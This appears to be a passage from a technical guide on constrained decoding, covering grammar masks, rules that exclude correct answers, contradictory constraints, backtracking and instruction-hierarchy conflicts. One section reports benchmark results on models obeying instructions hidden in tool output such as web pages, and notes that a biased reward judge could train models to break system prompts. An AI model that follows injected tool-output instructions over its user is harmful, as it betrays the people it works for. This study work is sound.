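Suppose the model gives "real" a probability of 0.02 and "major" 0.015, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to words the grammar forbids. The grammar allows only "disaster" after "real" and only "success" after "major".

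| Text | First word | Second word | Product | Under local masking | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "real disaster" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 57% | 0.4% |
| "major success" | 0.015 | 0.3 | 0.0045 | 43% | 99.6% |

A difference of half a percentage point decides the first word. The mask then makes "disaster" certain, which hides the model's original probability of one in a thousand. In the log, the feasible mass is 0.035 at the first word and 0.001 at the next. The earlier sign-language example, in which "THE" forced the model to write "THEREFORE", is a real case of the same failure.

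Keeping both drafts helps only if the decoder ranks them by their probabilities before masking. If it uses the probabilities after masking, "real disaster" still ranks first, by 57% to 43%. A look-ahead would also avoid the problem, and a prompt that lists the permitted words might too. Training with GrammarRL would instead teach the model to prefer "major" from the start.

### A rule that excludes the correct answer

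Searching harder does not help if the rule forbids what the task needs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* gives an example in TypeScript, a programming language with type checking. A small model was asked to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without a mask, it called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript permits. The type-checking mask did not support calls to functions defined later, so it blocked the rest of the name after "is", and the model wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The model then defined a helper called `isN` but never used it. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the forced name started a loop that continued until the model ran out of time or tokens.

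This mask also did not support imports, user-defined types or type inference. The table shows how the mask affected the percentage of programs that passed every unit test, on 159 problems at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | No mask | Type-checking mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 |
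| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 |

For CodeLlama, the mask raised the share of programs that compiled from 92.6% to 94.9%, but fewer of them worked. These losses are consistent with the proof that masking cannot lower usable accuracy, because the proof assumes that the rule allows the correct answer. The mask's type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 valid programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask. Time limits and crashes in the checking software also contributed to the losses.

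The results differed for TOML, a configuration file format simple enough to write a complete grammar for. The next table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the expected file.

| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | Comments forbidden | Space before "=" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

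The complete grammar helped the weakest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. Forbidding comments did no harm, probably because the models rarely wrote any. Banning a space before the equals sign made the largest model run out of time on 86.5% of its outputs but barely affected Qwen 2.5. Neither the size of the model nor the size of the restriction, then, reliably predicts how much harm a rule does.

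A developer who cannot widen the rule can train the model to prefer output that the rule allows. The study used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for TypeScript programs that the type checker accepted. On the 159 problems, Qwen's score with the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its 82.0% without it. After training, Gemma 2 2B scored about the same with and without the mask, but only because its unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training problems came from the benchmarks used for testing, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

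Training on the rule therefore only partly fixes the problem, and it is better to first find the correct answers that the rule excludes. A developer can do this by running the checker on answers known to be correct before using it as a mask. The mask would prevent the model from generating any answer the checker rejects.

### Rules that cannot all hold

Each rule in a set can be reasonable even though no text satisfies them all. Suppose a sentence must have at most four words, contain "gets cold" and end with "in the park". Checking the rules in pairs would find no conflict, because any two are compatible. But the two phrases together have five words, so no sentence can satisfy all three rules.

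If the rules contradict each other, combining them into one automaton reveals the conflict before the model writes anything, because no path reaches an accepting state. A solver can do the same for rules about fields and numbers. The budget-aware method described earlier also detects when a token limit is too low for any valid text.

Mao and Chen use a test that takes less computation to avoid impossible prompts in their benchmark of nested instructions. They keep a list of pairs that conflict, such as "all uppercase" and "all lowercase", and calculate the shortest and longest text that the remaining rules permit. A headline that must contain "report" and "policy" needs at least 13 characters, including the space between the words, so a limit of 10 would make the rules impossible to satisfy. The test also uses typical ratios, such as three to eight characters per word, so it can reject combinations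 that are unusual but possible.

When a program finds that the rules contradict each other, it should report the contradiction and let the author decide which rule to drop. No text can satisfy all of them, so a better search or more training would not help.

### Revising earlier choices

Sometimes a request is possible but an earlier choice has ruled it out. SureGen, the solver-based system from Previti and colleagues, removes values that would break the formal rules, but its forward version may leave only values that contradict the request. Previti and colleagues note that the most direct signal would be a very low probability for those values without the mask. Their backtracking version uses a simpler test, which is to ask the model. For each field, it does the following:

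1. The solver computes which values are still possible.
2. The program asks the model whether at least one of them suits the request.
3. If the model answers yes, it chooses a value from the list.
4. If it answers no, the program bars all the listed values for that field. It then undoes the most recent choices, one at a time, until the rules can be satisfied again.

If the program has undone every choice and the rules still have no solution, it reports that the request is impossible.

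In the laptop example, suppose the request is for a standard battery and the model chooses an i7 processor, 16 GB of memory, integrated graphics and a 512 GB disk. Only the extended battery is now possible, and the model rejects it as unsuitable for the request. The program bars the extended battery and starts undoing choices. Undoing the disk, graphics and memory is not enough, because the i7 alone rules out the standard battery, so the program undoes the processor too.

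| Field | Values possible on the second attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | i5 | i5 |
| RAM | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| GPU | integrated | integrated |
| Hard disk | 256, 512 or 1024 | 512 |
| Battery | standard | standard |

If the user had asked for a gaming laptop with a standard battery, the model might have rejected the i5, the only processor left. The program would then have barred the i5 and reported that the request was impossible.

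Previti and colleagues tested this version on 35 problems with up to 66 variables. They wrote several requests for each problem and kept the 98 cases in which a conflict arose with both versions. They then used a judge model to check whether any value in the finished configuration contradicted the request.

| Judge | Forward version, contradicts the request | Backtracking version, contradicts the request |
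|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 of 98 | 13 of 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 of 98 | 14 of 98 |

The test also included one impossible request for each of the 35 problems. The backtracking version identified 33 of them as impossible. In the other two, the model failed to detect that the remaining values did not suit the request, so the program returned a configuration. The test does not measure how often the method would wrongly call a possible request impossible.

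The improvement is large, but it was measured on requests chosen because they caused conflicts, so ordinary requests would benefit less. The method also relies on the model to judge its own options. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, generated the values, answered the questions and served as the first judge. GPT-5.5, the second judge, gave a similar result, which makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from a model agreeing with itself. Still, both judges are language models, and neither measures what a user wanted.

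Another limit is that a rejected value stays barred in every later attempt. Suppose a user will accept an extended battery only with dedicated graphics. If the model first chooses an i7 with integrated graphics, it will reject the extended battery, and the program will bar that battery. The program can then no longer produce an i7 with dedicated graphics and an extended battery, which would meet the request. The method therefore works best when each preference concerns a single field. Previti and colleagues accept this limit to keep the search short. The laptop has only 13 values to bar, compared with 108 complete configurations, and fields with unlimited numeric ranges could otherwise keep the program searching forever.

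### Failures that raise no error

A model can produce a valid text without timing out and still miss the point of the rule, as when it answers "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a question that had to be answered with exactly five numbers. The satisfaction rate doesn't reveal the problem because such texts pass. If a mask forced the text, the feasible mass usually drops just before the awkward words. If the model learned to write such texts in training, it gives them a high probability and the drop disappears, though scoring the texts with the base model can make it visible again. Rating the quality of passing texts separately is a more reliable check. The developer can then add the missing requirement to the rule, or a quality score to the reward.

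A soft rule can be too weak to have much effect. Suppose the words that fit the rule have a total probability of 1%, and a decoder multiplies their probabilities by 4.48, the boost that DECIDER gave a likely word in the earlier example. After rescaling, their total probability is only 4.3%. Raising it to 50% would take a factor of 99, or in general (1 − M) / M, where M is the feasible mass. DECIDER's own formula would boost such unlikely words by even less than 4.48.

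When the model's preference overrides the rule, switching the rule off hardly changes the satisfaction rate. The developer can then increase the boost, use a look-ahead to set the boost to the size needed, or make the rule hard. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model, is too high.

A trained model without a mask can also break a hard rule in fluent, confident text without raising an error. If the rule has an automaton, a developer can run it alongside the model and log the feasible mass, which is the total probability the model assigns to tokens the rule allows, without blocking anything. A value of 0.01 means the next token has a 99% chance of breaking the rule. The finished output should also go through the checker, which catches violations to which the model assigned low probability.

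For rules without an automaton, researchers have looked for warnings inside the model. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested three small models and classified two as giving no warning before a wrong answer. In its main example, misleading guidance led Phi-3-mini to answer 48 instead of 36, and an internal measure spiked 57 tokens before the model committed to that answer. Mistral-7B gave the same wrong answer with no spike, so the absence of a spike does not mean the output is correct.

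### When instructions compete

A trained model often breaks a rule because another instruction contradicts it. Developers usually put their rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions that should take priority over the user's messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of opposing rules, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain prose". Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when given one rule at a time. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. A high satisfaction rate on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a rule when another instruction conflicts with it.

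The lowest figure came from Llama-3.1-8B. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before it began to answer predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. A classifier that used only features of the prompt, such as which pair of rules it contained, was 80% accurate. On four of the conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also changed the internal activity directly, which raised compliance from 13.2% to 53.0%. The conflict was thus detectable in the model's internal activity even though its output showed no sign of it. Detecting it this way requires access to the model's internals, however, and a checker is simpler for rules about format.

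*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including commercial ones. It also covers instructions hidden in text that a tool returns, such as a web page. These instructions should not override the user's request. The table shows how often models obeyed the higher-priority instruction.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
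| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| Average without a conflict | 96.6% | 98.3% |

When the conflict came from a tool, the models followed format rules least often. On average, they kept to the required language, wording or structure 49.8% of the time, but resisted leaking information 80.3% of the time. This matters for any program that reads a model's output.

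Adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, along with other clauses that strengthened it, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when the user's request conflicted with the rule. The score fell to 85.0% with a stricter version that told the model to refuse with a set phrase. That test required the phrase as well as compliance with the rule, so the drop does not show that models broke the original rule more often. The scores can also overstate how well a cautious model follows rules, because a refusal can count as obeying a prohibition.

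Models that handle two levels of priority well do worse with many. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) introduced 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 42.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 39.5%, although it scored above 99% on tests with two levels. Changing the priority numbers without changing their order lowered accuracy by about eight points. A developer with many sources of instructions can avoid some of these failures by resolving the priorities in ordinary code and giving the model only the rules that remain.

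Training data may contribute to the problem. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge whether answers follow instructions. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the judges often preferred the answer that obeyed the user. On examples from one set with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. If such a judge supplies the reward, reinforcement learning will teach the model to break the system prompt while the average reward rises.

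### Instructions of equal rank

Sometimes no instruction has priority, so the best response is to point out the contradiction. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contradictory requests, such as one for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. Most commercial models could recognise such conflicts when asked to look for them, with F1 scores of 87.3 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 84.9 for GPT-4o. But when asked to write the email, they often didn't mention the conflict. Given one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered directly 97.5% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. Models were more likely to follow the constraint that came later in the prompt.

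He and colleagues then added a prompt that told the models to check for conflicts and ask for clarification. GPT-4o asked for clarification on about 96% of requests with one conflict, but also on about 40% of requests with none. An automaton or solver is better at finding contradictions between formal rules because it doesn't flag compatible rules as contradictory.

Models also often fail to report conflicts when the instructions concern roles instead of formats. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-size models to take two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly, the models identified the conflict 72% of the time, but they mentioned it in only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks. In 45% of answers they followed one role and dropped the other, and 35% of the apparent compromises still favoured one side. An evaluation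 should therefore measure how often a model reports a conflict, as well as how often it recognises one.

### Rules inside rules

Nested instructions can be hard for a model to follow even when they don't contradict each other. Mao and Chen's test, described earlier, has 150 prompts at each of four depths. At depth 0, the rules apply to the whole answer, and at depth 3 they apply to parts within parts. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model satisfied every rule.

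| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash tended to get an outer structure wrong, which made every rule inside it fail too. A mask for the structure would prevent many of these failures. DeepSeek-R1 more often built the structure but missed individual rules inside it.

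The hardest rule was an exact character count, which the seven models satisfied only 53.5% of the time. An exact word count was next, at 67.3%. An automaton can enforce either count, but doing so may cut a sentence short or pad it. Letting the model write freely and then asking it to revise the parts that fail is often better.

Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so current scores are probably higher. The tests are still useful because a developer can run the same comparison on any model by giving it each rule alone, the rules together, and the rules with a competing instruction.

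### Diagnosing a conflict

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy when decoding | Remedy when training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible start turns into valid nonsense | An early word led into a trap | Look for low feasible mass soon after the choice | Use a look-ahead, or rank several drafts by unmasked probability | Train under the mask, but score without it |
| Loops, or outputs that hit the token limit | The rule excludes good answers | Run the checker on known correct answers and read the blocked tokens | Widen the rule | Train the model towards the rule if it cannot change |
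| No valid output exists | The rules contradict each other, or the limit is too short | Combine the rules in an automaton or solver | Report the conflict and drop a rule | Correct the rules before training |
| A valid output ignores the request | An earlier choice removed the suitable values | Ask whether any remaining value suits the request | Backtrack | Add examples that plan for the later fields |
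| Every output passes but quality falls | The rule leaves out part of its purpose | Rate the quality of passing outputs | Add the missing requirement | Add a quality score to the reward |
| A soft rule changes almost nothing | The boost or reward is too weak | Compare results with the rule switched off | Increase the boost or make the rule hard | Lower β and watch quality |
| Fluent text breaks the rule without warning | Another instruction won, or training was incomplete | Run the checker on every output, with and without competing instructions | Add a mask, or redraw failed outputs | Train on conflicts, with a checker supplying the labels |
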